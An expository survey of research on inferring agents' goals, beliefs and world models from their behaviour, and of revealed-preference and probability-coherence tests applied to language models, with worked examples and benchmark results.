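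This argument assumes a programming language in which such operations are short, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. It also shows only that the wrong pairs are simple. Simplicity favours them over the right pair only if the right pair is noticeably more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture. They point out that human biases are intricate. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and nobody has found a simple way to infer goals from behaviour.

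This evidence shows that the right pair is complex, but the policy is complex too, since it includes the same odd responses to chocolate and wine. The right pair could still be the shortest way to generate the policy, and the three simple pairs would then be slightly longer. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so even 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely.

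Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer is that the right pair specifies which of a person's choices are mistakes, and the policy does not. If no short calculation can extract this information from the policy, the right pair has to be longer, but whether such a calculation exists is an open question. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss because it is built from the right pair. Either could be a few bits shorter, depending on the programming language, and no observation of the agent shows which language to use.

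This ambiguity matters to someone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Applying an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that without further assumptions, any policy such a helper adopts could turn out to be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of the agent's choices in the same environment, because every compatible pair predicts the same ones.

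### What assumptions about the agent can do

People judge one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and hope a small number will be enough.

Fairly mild assumptions rule out the strange readings of the umbrella adviser. If it tends to choose what it prefers, it is not acting against its preferences. If its utility depends only on the weather and the umbrella, its goal cannot simply be to give the advice it gives. Suppose the tester also assumes that the adviser maximises expected utility, knows the true chance of rain under each sky and loses 1 unit of utility from carrying the umbrella. It recommends the umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.40, so the loss from getting wet must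 be more than 2.5 units. It advises against the umbrella when the chance is 0.07 (1/15 before rounding), so the loss must be less than 15 units.

Further choices narrow the range, but they can also mislead a tester whose assumptions are wrong. When the barometer is falling, the true chance of rain is 0.26, and the original program C recommends leaving the umbrella at home. The tester then concludes that C's penalty for getting wet is between 2.5 and 3.9, but the penalty in C's code is 2. The tester has mistaken C's false belief about rain for a stronger dislike of getting wet.

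A common weaker assumption is noisy rationality, under which an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The agent sometimes makes mistakes, but it makes worse ones less often. This assumption allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones, so a person who makes the same mistake every day appears to want the result. Some researchers therefore model particular biases, such as impatience, and estimate them together with the goals. The estimated goals can still be wrong if the agent has a bias that the model omits.

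### Two world models that fit the same behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume much more about the agent and ask what an observer can then predict about its choices when its environment changes. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its world model, which is its model of what follows from each action. The observer sees the utility of each outcome and so knows the agent's goal.

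They represent both the environment and the agent's world model as structural causal models. Each model has observed variables and latent (unobserved) ones. Each observed variable is a fixed function of some of the other variables, these dependencies form no loops, and the latent variables have a probability distribution. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. Two models can therefore give the same probabilities for everything in the original environment but different probabilities after an intervention.

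The main assumption, called grounding, is that for every available decision, the agent's world model gives the same probabilities for all the observed variables as the environment does. This means the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions where the observer has seen it act.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and its utility is 1 if the treatment helps the patient and 0 otherwise. The patient's blood pressure is either healthy or unhealthy. Patients fall into five equally common latent types. The AI now has to treat patients who also take a second drug that makes everyone's blood pressure healthy. The table shows which types each treatment helps, with and without the second drug, under two possible world models.

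| Type | Blood pressure without the second drug | Helped without the second drug | Helped with it, first model | Helped with it, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | by 1 only | by 1 only | by 1 only |
| 2 | unhealthy | by 1 only | by neither | by 0 only |
| 3 | unhealthy | by 0 only | by 1 only | by 0 only |
| 4 | healthy | by both | by both | by both |
| 5 | unhealthy | by neither | by 1 only | by 0 only |

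The two models agree completely about patients without the second drug. For patients with the second drug, the first model predicts that treatment 1 helps 80% and treatment 0 helps 20%, so an AI with that model chooses treatment 1. The second model predicts that treatment 1 helps 40% and treatment 0 helps 80%, so an AI with that model chooses treatment 0. An observer can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has.

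The observer can still put limits on the preference gap, the difference in expected utility between the treatments according to the AI's model. Blood pressure was already healthy in 40% of patients, and the second drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 helps all of them, which contributes 0.4 to its success rate, and treatment 0 helps half, which contributes 0.2. The data do not show how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure were healthy. If treatment 0 would help all of them and treatment 1 none, treatment 1's advantage is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. If the reverse is true, treatment 0's advantage is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Both of these lower bounds, which Bellot and colleagues derive, are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

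Their first theorem generalises this calculation to any intervention that fixes some variables at known values. An observer can rule out a choice if some alternative has higher expected utility even under the assumptions least favourable to the alternative. Those assumptions are that, in cases where the variables did not already have the fixed values, the alternative always fails and the choice always succeeds. If no alternative passes this test, some world models fit all the data and still favour the choice.

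Ruling out a choice is therefore easier when the intervention makes little difference. Suppose 90% of patients already had healthy blood pressure, and those patients contributed 0.8 to treatment 1's success rate and 0.4 to treatment 0's. The other 10% could add at most 0.1 to either rate. With the second drug, treatment 1's success rate would be at least 0.8 and treatment 0's at most 0.5, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

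The AI's own preferences play almost no part in these calculations. The observer needs to know what each treatment does, so the AI must have tried both, but a clinical trial would provide the same information. The conclusions about the AI's beliefs come from the grounding assumption. With a weaker version that lets the AI's probabilities differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of 0.1, Bellot and colleagues put the limits at about −0.55 and −0.88. If the observer knows that the mechanism behind blood pressure has changed but not how, the limits fall to −1, and past behaviour rules out nothing.

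Some of the agent's beliefs cannot be inferred from its choices even in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues say that an agent believes its decision is fair if, according to its world model, the person affected would have the same expected utility had they belonged to a different group. They prove that, given the agent's behaviour, the difference between these two expected utilities can lie anywhere in a range of width 1 that always includes zero. An observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour that the agent believes its decision is unfair, or that the agent believes its decision is nearly fair.

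They also give limits on its beliefs about harm, which is the chance that a person would have done better under another decision. The printed formula for these limits cannot be right. If a treatment helps everyone, nobody would have done better without it, so the harm is zero. Under the formula, however, the harm would be at least as large as the alternative treatment's success rate.

### Recovering transition probabilities from a policy

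Grounding is an assumption about what goes on inside the agent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the agent is competent, which a tester might be able to measure, and proves that a competent agent's policy must contain accurate information about its environment.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed transition probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is its number of steps. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The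 proof does not assume that the agent has beliefs or maximises anything.

Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and a tester wants to find this number from a robot's policy. The tester gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left first and then get the door to open at most k times in 50 presses, or it can turn right first and then get the door to open more than k times. Either way, the robot then goes back to the button and presses it 50 times, so its first move amounts to a bet on the number of openings.

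When k is small, the better bet is "more than k". The tester raises k one step at a time and notes when the robot switches. The chance of at most 34 openings is 0.43, and the chance of at most 35 is 0.55, so the best policy switches at k = 35. Dividing 35 by 50 gives the tester an estimate of 0.70. A robot with a failure rate of 0.04 also has to switch at 35, because betting the wrong way at 34 or 35 would reduce its chance of winning by more than that rate allows. Even a robot with a failure rate of 0.5 has to switch at 34, 35 or 36.

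Each press adds two steps to the goal, one to reach the button and press it and one for the result. With the opening move, 50 presses make a goal of depth 101. For a true transition probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, this bound is about 0.23 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. For any failure rate below 1, it shrinks towards zero as depth increases. Even an agent that often fails at long goals must have a policy that accurately reflects its environment, provided its success rate is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible.

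The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a door opens once in a thousand presses, the chance of no openings in 50 presses is 95%. The robot bets on "at most 0" straight away, and the tester's estimate is zero. An agent can be competent at this depth without knowing that the door ever opens, which would matter if the rare event were an accident.

Measuring competence is also hard, because the failure rate compares the agent with the best possible policy. To know how well that policy would do, the tester generally needs the probabilities that the queries are supposed to reveal. A tester who can watch the robot press the button thousands of times could estimate the probability directly by counting how often the door opens. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what capable agents must have learned than for studying their environments.

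Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the queries on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 random steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them, but the method still worked on average. These agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience, so the experiment shows that the queries can recover a model known to be there, but does not test agents built without one.

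A second theorem shows that if an agent pursues only immediate goals, its policy puts no limit on any transition probability. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to reach the goal at the next step, so it makes the same choice whether two actions succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. If all actions have the same effects, every policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

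This result concerns goals that either succeed or fail. One-step choices can reveal more when the stakes are known, as in the umbrella example, but only if the tester assumes that the system maximises expected utility. Richens and colleagues avoid that assumption. Economists usually justify it with axioms about consistent preferences, which a tester can check separately.

### Containing a model and using one

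In this theorem, "contains a world model" means that someone who knows the agent's policy can calculate the transition probabilities from it. Similarly, a reader could work out the length of the lunar day from a printed tide table, although the table itself does no calculation. Richens and colleagues state that they have not proved that the agent uses its model, for instance to plan.

Lookup tables can pass all the either-or queries. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With 50 values of k for each transition, there are 100,000 possible queries, and a table with one entry per query can store the best first move for each. A second table with 400 entries can store the action to take in each state to move towards any other. Both tables are small enough to store, unlike Block's, and an agent that follows them and keeps count of its attempts will do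 as well as possible on every query without calculating any probabilities.

The distinction is not always sharp. For each transition, the first table's entries are "more than k" for k below some number and "at most k" from that number on. To save space, a programmer could store only that number, which is the transition probability in fiftieths. The table would then have 2,000 entries. The agent would look up the number and compare it with k, and most people would call this using a model, though a crude one. Both versions have the same policy, so no black-box test can tell them apart. That requires looking inside the system, for example by altering an internal value and checking whether the system's choices change accordingly.

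The theorem also recovers the environment's true probabilities, which need not be the agent's beliefs. Richens and colleagues note that if the agent is competent by the standards of its own world model, rather than in reality, the same queries recover that model, whether or not it is accurate. But this version assumes that the agent has a world model, so it cannot be used as evidence that the agent has one. The method can also miss some of what an agent knows, because an agent with an accurate model and a poor planner may fail so many goals that little of the model can be recovered from its policy.

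### How the two results fit together

Richens and colleagues recover a world model from an agent's policy, while Bellot and colleagues describe an agent whose behaviour fits two different world models. These results are consistent because the two papers define "world model" differently. Richens and colleagues mean a list of transition probabilities, while Bellot and colleagues also include the causal mechanisms that produce them.

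Suppose a new patient arrives at each step in the medical example, and the AI pursues long goals such as helping at least 30 of the next 50 patients. If the AI is competent enough, either-or queries can recover the probability of each combination of blood pressure and recovery after each treatment. But grounding already takes these probabilities as given, and they are the same in both world models in the table. The models differ on the effect of the second drug, and no goal in the original clinic depends on that effect.

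Richens and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their discussion of related work, arguing that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If two variables change together in a single step, the transition probabilities usually do not show which one causes the other. An agent can achieve every goal in its environment without knowing this, but it may need to know once something outside that environment takes control of one of the variables.

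The ambiguity disappears if the AI can prescribe the second drug itself. The drug's effects are then among the transition probabilities, and goals that involve the drug will reveal them. Bellot and colleagues have a corresponding result for agents grounded in several environments with different variables held fixed. Each additional environment can tighten the limits on the preference gap.

Both papers avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by making the goal known. Richens and colleagues let the tester set the goal, and an agent that pursued a different one would not count as competent. Bellot and colleagues let the observer see the agent's utility, but they also calculate the effect of the agent adopting a proxy for it. If the proxy is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the treatment helps, the limits in the medical example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer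 knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the measured utility, both limits fall to −1, and even a grounded, perfectly rational agent could choose either treatment.

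## Experiments on whether language models choose like a rational agent

Testers usually don't know a language model's goals or beliefs, but they can still check whether its choices are rationalisable, meaning that a rational agent with some set of goals and beliefs could have made them. Economists developed methods for checking this in people, and researchers now use them on language models.

### What it means to pass

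The methods use representation theorems. Each theorem gives conditions, called axioms, that choices satisfy if and only if some rational agent could have made them. Different theorems use different standards of rationality. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using these theorems to evaluate and train language models, and covers three standards: having coherent probabilities, maximising some utility function, and maximising expected utility.

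An agent that meets the standard could have made a model's choices if and only if those choices satisfy all the axioms. When they do, no further analysis of them can show that the model falls short of the standard, though its answers to different questions still might. The axioms only compare the model's answers with one another, so the tester doesn't need to know any correct answers and can easily generate large numbers of questions.

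Passing these tests shows less than agreeing with a particular ideal reasoner would. As Andrews points out, the rational agent that fits the choices may have absurd beliefs or terrible goals. Umbrella program C would pass every test of this kind because it maximises expected utility, even though its prior and its penalty for getting wet are both wrong.

### Probabilities that guarantee a loss

Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a probability as the price at which someone would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A tester could then sell the model half a ticket on each event. The model pays 0.30 for the one on rain and 0.25 for the one on no rain, a total of 0.55. Exactly one of them pays out 0.50, so the model loses 0.05 whether or not it rains.

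A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if a single probability distribution fits them all. Andrews measures incoherence by the largest loss that a tester can guarantee when the stakes add up to at most 1:

L = max over b of [ min over ω of Σ bᵢ (1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ) ].

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the tester's stake on that event, which is negative if the tester sells. 1ᵢ(ω) equals 1 if event i happens in outcome ω and 0 if it doesn't. The tester looks for the stakes with the best worst-case profit. In the rain example, both stakes are −0.5 and L is 0.05. A computer can find the best stakes efficiently for longer lists of events, and the result accounts for every logical relation between them. But L is also zero for a model that assigns a probability of 0.99 to rain in the Sahara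 tomorrow and 0.01 to no rain.

Most experiments have checked particular rules of probability rather than calculating L. One rule is that two events together cannot be more likely than either one of them. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested this on 50 items in English. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke the rule, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. Across ten languages, Haiku's rate ranged from 5% to 15%.

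The same benchmark measures how often a model's probability moves the wrong way as a dose increases, and all five models did this 28% to 33% of the time. The benchmark lists these reversals among violations of the probability axioms, but an agent can coherently believe that a larger dose works less well. The reversals may be mistakes about the world, but by de Finetti's theorem a tester could not build a Dutch book from them.

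A model can follow one rule and still give incoherent answers across many related questions. Andrews reports that Paleka and colleagues (2025) asked models to forecast logically linked events, such as an event and its negation, and found substantial inconsistencies even in models that reason at length before answering. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate.

### Predictions that drift

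Bayes' rule also restricts how probabilities change over time. Before dawn, umbrella program A gives rain a probability of 0.2. It gives dark cloud a probability of 0.4, which would raise the probability of rain to 0.4, and clear sky a probability of 0.6, which would lower it to 1/15. The average of these later probabilities is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/15 = 0.2, the same as the probability before dawn. This holds for every Bayesian agent, because if the average were higher, the agent would already have reason to raise its current probability. A sequence of predictions with this property is a martingale.

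A tester can check the property without knowing the model's beliefs about the world. Suppose a prompt lists some coin tosses and the model gives heads a probability of 0.60 on the next one. If the tester adds one more head to the prompt, the probability rises to 0.70. For a Bayesian, adding a tail instead must lower it to 0.45, because 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60. If it falls only to 0.50, the average is 0.62, and the model's predictions are not those of a Bayesian. The tester can continue by sampling tosses from the model's predictions and adding them to the prompt. Over many such runs, a Bayesian's average prediction would stay at 0.60 however many tosses the tester added.

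Andrews reports that Kim and colleagues (2026) found violations of a martingale property when they resampled language models' predictions in a similar way. Further training that rewarded self-consistency reduced the violations.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ran a one-step version in medical diagnosis. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, leaving out one of the patient's attributes. They then asked for the probability of the condition given each value of that attribute, and for how likely each value was. The average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each value was, should equal the first answer. They also trained a baseline on the true probabilities, using a random forest, a statistical method that averages many decision trees. The language models' answers were typically much less consistent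 than the baseline's, and no model was best throughout.

Passing the test would show little on its own. Program C has a prior of 0.4, assigns dark cloud a probability of 0.5, and has posteriors of 0.64 and 0.16. Since 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.40, its predictions form a martingale and it passes, even though its prior is wrong. A system that ignores all evidence and always answers 0.60 also passes.

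### Choosing from a budget

The next test doesn't use probabilities. Suppose a model has 10 to spend on two goods. When the first good costs 1 and the second costs 2, the model buys 2 of the first and 4 of the second, or (2,4). When the prices are 2 and 1, it buys (4,2). Each time, the model spends all 10, but it could have bought the other bundle for 8 and spent the remaining 2 on more goods. If more is always better, the first choice shows that the model strictly prefers (2,4) to (4,2) and the second shows the opposite, so no utility function is consistent with both choices.

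The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out this kind of contradiction, including in longer cycles of choices. If a chain of choices shows that bundle x is at least as good as bundle y, the agent must never choose y when x costs strictly less than y. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of budget choices satisfies the axiom if and only if some continuous, concave and increasing utility function explains all of them.

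Afriat also proposed a measure of how far choices fall short of consistency, the critical cost efficiency index. The tester counts a choice as evidence of a preference only if the rejected bundle cost no more than a fraction e of the budget. The index is the upper limit of the values of e that produce no contradiction. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 8 out of 10, so the contradiction disappears when e is below 0.8, and the index is 0.8. A trader could exploit such a model by buying each bundle when it costs 8 and selling it to the model when it costs 10, making a profit of 4 for every 20 the model spends.

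The index can miss a violation when two bundles cost the same. Suppose both goods cost 1, and a model spends 10 on (5,5) when (8,2) would also have cost 10. Later, at prices of 2 and 1, it spends 18 on (8,2) when (5,5) would have cost 15. These choices violate the axiom, but any e below 1 removes the earlier comparison, so the index is still 1. Andrews proves that if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range and the model always spends its whole budget, such ties have zero probability. The proof also requires each choice to depend only on that round's prices and income.

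### Budget experiments on language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which newer models have long since replaced. In each run, the model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at different prices. The goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Over 100 runs for each pair of goods, the model's index averaged between 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people in a parallel experiment. Random choices rarely do so well, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers broke the axiom.

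They then changed how the prompt presented the same kind of problem. One version changed the price format from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", which leaves the budget unchanged. In another version, the model picked from 11 listed bundles instead of dividing the points itself.

| Goods | Original wording | Price turned round | 11 listed bundles |
|---|---|---|---|
| two risky assets | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
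| money now or later | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| money for self or other | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

People's consistency also fell, but by less than GPT-3.5's. The model's near-perfect score therefore described its behaviour only with the original wording, and could not have been used to predict its scores in the other formats.

Splitting the points in proportion to the two numbers in the prompt would come close to producing the original scores. Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions to the choices and found that GPT-3.5 put almost equal weight on the two goods in every domain, with a curvature parameter between 0.47 and 0.52. An agent with equal weights and a curvature of exactly 0.5 maximises √x + √y, where x and y are the amounts of the two goods. If 1 point buys 3 units of the first good or 1 unit of the second, this agent spends 75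 points on the first and 25 on the second, and it follows the same proportional rule at all other prices. A system that followed this rule without considering what the goods were worth would therefore score a perfect 1.

The same rule applied to the reworded prices would spend more points on the more expensive good, so the system would buy equal amounts of both whatever they cost. GPT-3.5's purchases of risky assets and of money over time did almost stop responding to prices. But always buying equal amounts would still be perfectly consistent, so the rule does not explain why the index fell. Chen and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism, but they suggest that in unfamiliar formats the model may have fallen back on common phrases in its training data, such as "50-50 split".

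*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the risk and social tasks with four newer models. For risk, the average index was 1.000 for GPT and DeepSeek, 0.980 for Qwen and 0.953 for Llama. For money shared with another person, the averages ranged from 0.968 to 0.999. Comparable experiments on people have found averages of 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and 0.860 to 0.967 for sharing.

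The role a prompt assigns to a model can also affect how consistently it chooses. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as, for example, an elderly decision maker or one with a college education, and its consistency did not change. But Andrews reports that Wen (2025) found a substantial fall in consistency when the prompt assigned a professional role, such as economist or biotechnology expert. Andrews recommends keeping one role throughout each set of questions, since an economist and a biotechnologist need not have the same preferences. This makes the test fairer, but a pass then applies only to the role tested.

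### The axioms of expected utility

Afriat's test accepts any increasing utility function over bundles, including those of agents who do not weight outcomes by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a test for expected utility. They proved that an agent's preferences over gambles with known probabilities maximise the expected value of some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

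- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles, though it may be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. An agent that prefers a certain $100 to an 80% chance of $140 must also prefer a 25% chance of $100 to a 20% chance of $140, because the new pair is the old one with a 75% chance of getting nothing mixed in.

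Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, turned each axiom into prompts. To test completeness, they asked a model to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then swapped the order of the options and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted a violation. To test continuity, they offered a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of winning $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. The model passed if it switched only once between the certain amount and the gamble.

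Switching only once shows that the model consistently prefers a better chance of the larger prize. Expected utility also requires this, so a failure counts against the model even though this is not quite a test of continuity. As Andrews notes, continuity axioms have no content for a finite list of options, because the point of exact indifference may lie between two options on the list.

Tak and colleagues found that, across model families and sizes, models generating reasoning text before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. Models that answered immediately often failed basic requirements.

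In a closer examination of one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B chose a gamble over a guaranteed amount almost exactly when the gamble's average payoff was higher, but it strongly avoided gambles with unknown probabilities. When prompted to act afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the payoff, yet its overall score on the axioms fell only modestly. The axioms test whether preferences are consistent with one another, and an agent that always takes the safe option can be as consistent as one that maximises its average payoff.

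The model may also be answering a different question from the one the tester intended. Qwen3-4B was asked to choose between receiving $20 and receiving $30. It wrote in its reasoning that an AI cannot receive money and that it should therefore answer "Indifferent", but its final answer was the $30. When the prompt told it to act angry, its final answer was "Indifferent". An agent that is indifferent between all options satisfies all four axioms.

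Moral choices seem less consistent than choices about money. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of dilemmas each, with varying severity and two orders of presentation. In 36 of the 60 cases, a model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. The model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only eight cases. GPT-5.2's choices fitted a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, the most of any model.

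### Preferences in a single token

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single token, A or B, without any reasoning text. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. For the seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster recorded the logits, the raw scores a model converts into probabilities for its next token. For the other five, they estimated the probabilities from repeated answers or from probabilities the provider disclosed.

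These experiments treat the difference between two logits as a difference in utility. Softmax, the usual way of turning logits into probabilities, gives the same choice probabilities as adding independent Gumbel noise to each logit and picking the highest. Any set of logits can therefore be read as the utilities of an agent with noisy judgement. Whether the model has stable preferences depends on whether these utilities stay consistent from one prompt to another.

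The language models chose like a rational agent in some ways. Every model passed every comparison in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. On the transitivity tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 was consistent 86% of the time, and the other 11 models were consistent at least 96% of the time.

The models did much worse when only the presentation of the choice changed. Buchanan and Foster asked them to choose between two copies of the same portfolio, labelled A and B. Their index is 1 if a model is equally likely to pick either label and 0 if it always picks the same one. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1.

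In another test, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which should not affect the odds between those two. Scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4, which corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds, to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to a change of 17%. The odds can change without reversing the preference, and Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are more stable than the strength of their preferences.

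A model that chose by coin toss would score a perfect 1 on both of these presentation tests, because its odds would always be even. A high score is therefore not always a good sign. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest on both tests but also had by far the weakest response to returns and risk, so its scores may partly reflect choice probabilities that stayed close to 50–50.

These results seem to contradict Tak and colleagues' finding that models often fail basic requirements when they do not reason before answering. This may be partly because the experiments treat the order of the options differently. Tak and colleagues count it as a violation if a model changes its answer when the options are swapped, whereas Buchanan and Foster average over the two orders before testing transitivity and most of the other axioms.

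Suppose a model favours the first option, A, by 3 logits when A is portfolio X and by 1 logit when A is the other portfolio. It picks A 95% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second, so it usually chooses whichever portfolio comes first. Averaging over the two orders gives a preference for X of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 logit and a bias towards A of (3 + 1)/2 = 2 logits. Averaging is a sensible way to look for an underlying preference, but a user who asks the question once gets the biased choice. Buchanan and Foster report that the bias matters mainly when the options are nearly equal.

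They also estimated each model's risk aversion. All 12 models were risk-averse, but the degree varied by a factor of nearly four. For example, the estimate for Qwen3 8B implies that it prefers a portfolio with a 10% return and a 35% standard deviation to one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation, while the estimate for Ministral 3 implies the opposite. An expected-utility maximiser could have either preference, so a tester who wants a particular level of caution has to specify it.

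Researchers still disagree about how far large models satisfy the axioms. Andrews cites Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models mostly satisfy them, and Ajayi and colleagues (2026), who found substantial remaining incoherence in stress tests.

### Testing beliefs and utilities together

An agent can make consistent choices from budgets without having stable beliefs. Suppose a model can buy tickets that pay 1 if it rains and tickets that pay 1 if it stays dry. When it has 10 to spend, and rain tickets cost 2 and dry tickets cost 1, it buys 4 rain tickets and 2 dry ones. Later it has 100 to spend, the prices are swapped, and it buys 20 rain tickets and 40 dry ones.

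These choices satisfy Afriat's test, because the larger bundle would have cost 80 at the earlier prices and the model had only 10. But suppose the model maximises expected utility and each extra unit of money is worth no more to it than the last. Buying more rain tickets than dry ones when they cost twice as much then makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, so the probability of rain must be at least 2/3. By the same reasoning, the later choice implies that the probability of rain is at most 1/3, so no single belief about the weather fits both choices.

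Echenique and Saito (2015) found the general condition that rules out such cases. A finite set of choices satisfies it if and only if one probability distribution and one concave utility function for money explain them all. Of the three standards Andrews covers, this is the closest to the Bayesian expected-utility maximiser, and he writes that nobody appears to have tested it on language models. It may be too strict for some purposes, because it rules out extra caution about unknown probabilities, which some people consider sensible and which Tak and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B.

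### Stated beliefs and actual decisions

Language models allow a more direct test because the tester can ask them for probabilities. However, a stated probability may have nothing to do with how the model decides. Yamin and colleagues developed a way to check whether the two are connected without knowing the model's utilities.

Yamin and colleagues used four diagnosis tasks. Two came from real patient records, on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two, on fever and crying in children, came from probability models built by a paediatrics specialist. For each task they sampled 200 cases and repeated each one five times. In one context, the model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate context, with the same evidence, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. Separate contexts prevent the model from adjusting its decision to match a probability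 it has just written. They also knew whether each patient had the condition, but did not include this in the prompts. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, which made 16 pairs of model and task.

They compared the models with a near-rational agent, whose choice probabilities maximise expected utility minus a penalty, so the models did not have to maximise expected utility perfectly. Depending on the penalty, such an agent might make random mistakes, with worse ones less likely, or be reluctant to depart from a default policy. The agent's utility can depend on its action and on whether the patient has the condition, but not on the other details of the case. Without this restriction, any choices would pass the tests, because an agent could simply value doing whatever it does in each case. A near-rational agent that reported its true beliefs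 would satisfy two conditions, sufficiency and monotonicity.

**Sufficiency** means that, once the tester knows the stated probability, the decision gives no further information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states a probability of 30% for 200 patients, then diagnoses the condition in 100 of them and rules it out in the rest. If 45 of the diagnosed patients and 15 of the others are ill, the model's decisions reflect information that its stated probabilities leave out.

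All 16 pairs failed this condition. Yamin and colleagues estimated how much information the decision added, and the 95% confidence interval was above zero for each pair. To test whether this information was useful, they trained random forests to predict the illness from the stated probability, with and without the decision. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama and by about 5% to 6% for the other models.

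The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 pairs, including all four on heart disease. For DeepSeek on crying children, adding the decision made the predictions 3.5% worse. So although every pair failed, many of the failures were too small to help with prediction.

If a model fails this condition, either it is not close to rational or its stated probabilities are not the full beliefs on which it acts. A model that maximises expected utility can fail for the second reason. Suppose such a model diagnoses a disease whenever it believes the probability is above 30%, but rounds its stated probabilities to the nearest ten percentage points. It will report both 26% and 34% as 30%, but diagnose the disease only at 34%.

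**Monotonicity** means that as the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill. Diagnosing the condition is presumably one such action, but it isn't obvious how deferring ranks. Yamin and colleagues therefore sorted the cases into five groups by stated probability and searched for the best-fitting relative values of the three actions.

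For example, suppose the values are 1 for diagnosing, 0 for ruling out and 0.5 for deferring. A group with 20% diagnoses and 40% deferrals averages 0.4. If the next group has 30% diagnoses and 40% deferrals, it averages 0.5, a rise of 0.1. The test statistic is the smallest rise between neighbouring groups whose choices differ, with the values of the three choices set to make this smallest rise as large as possible.

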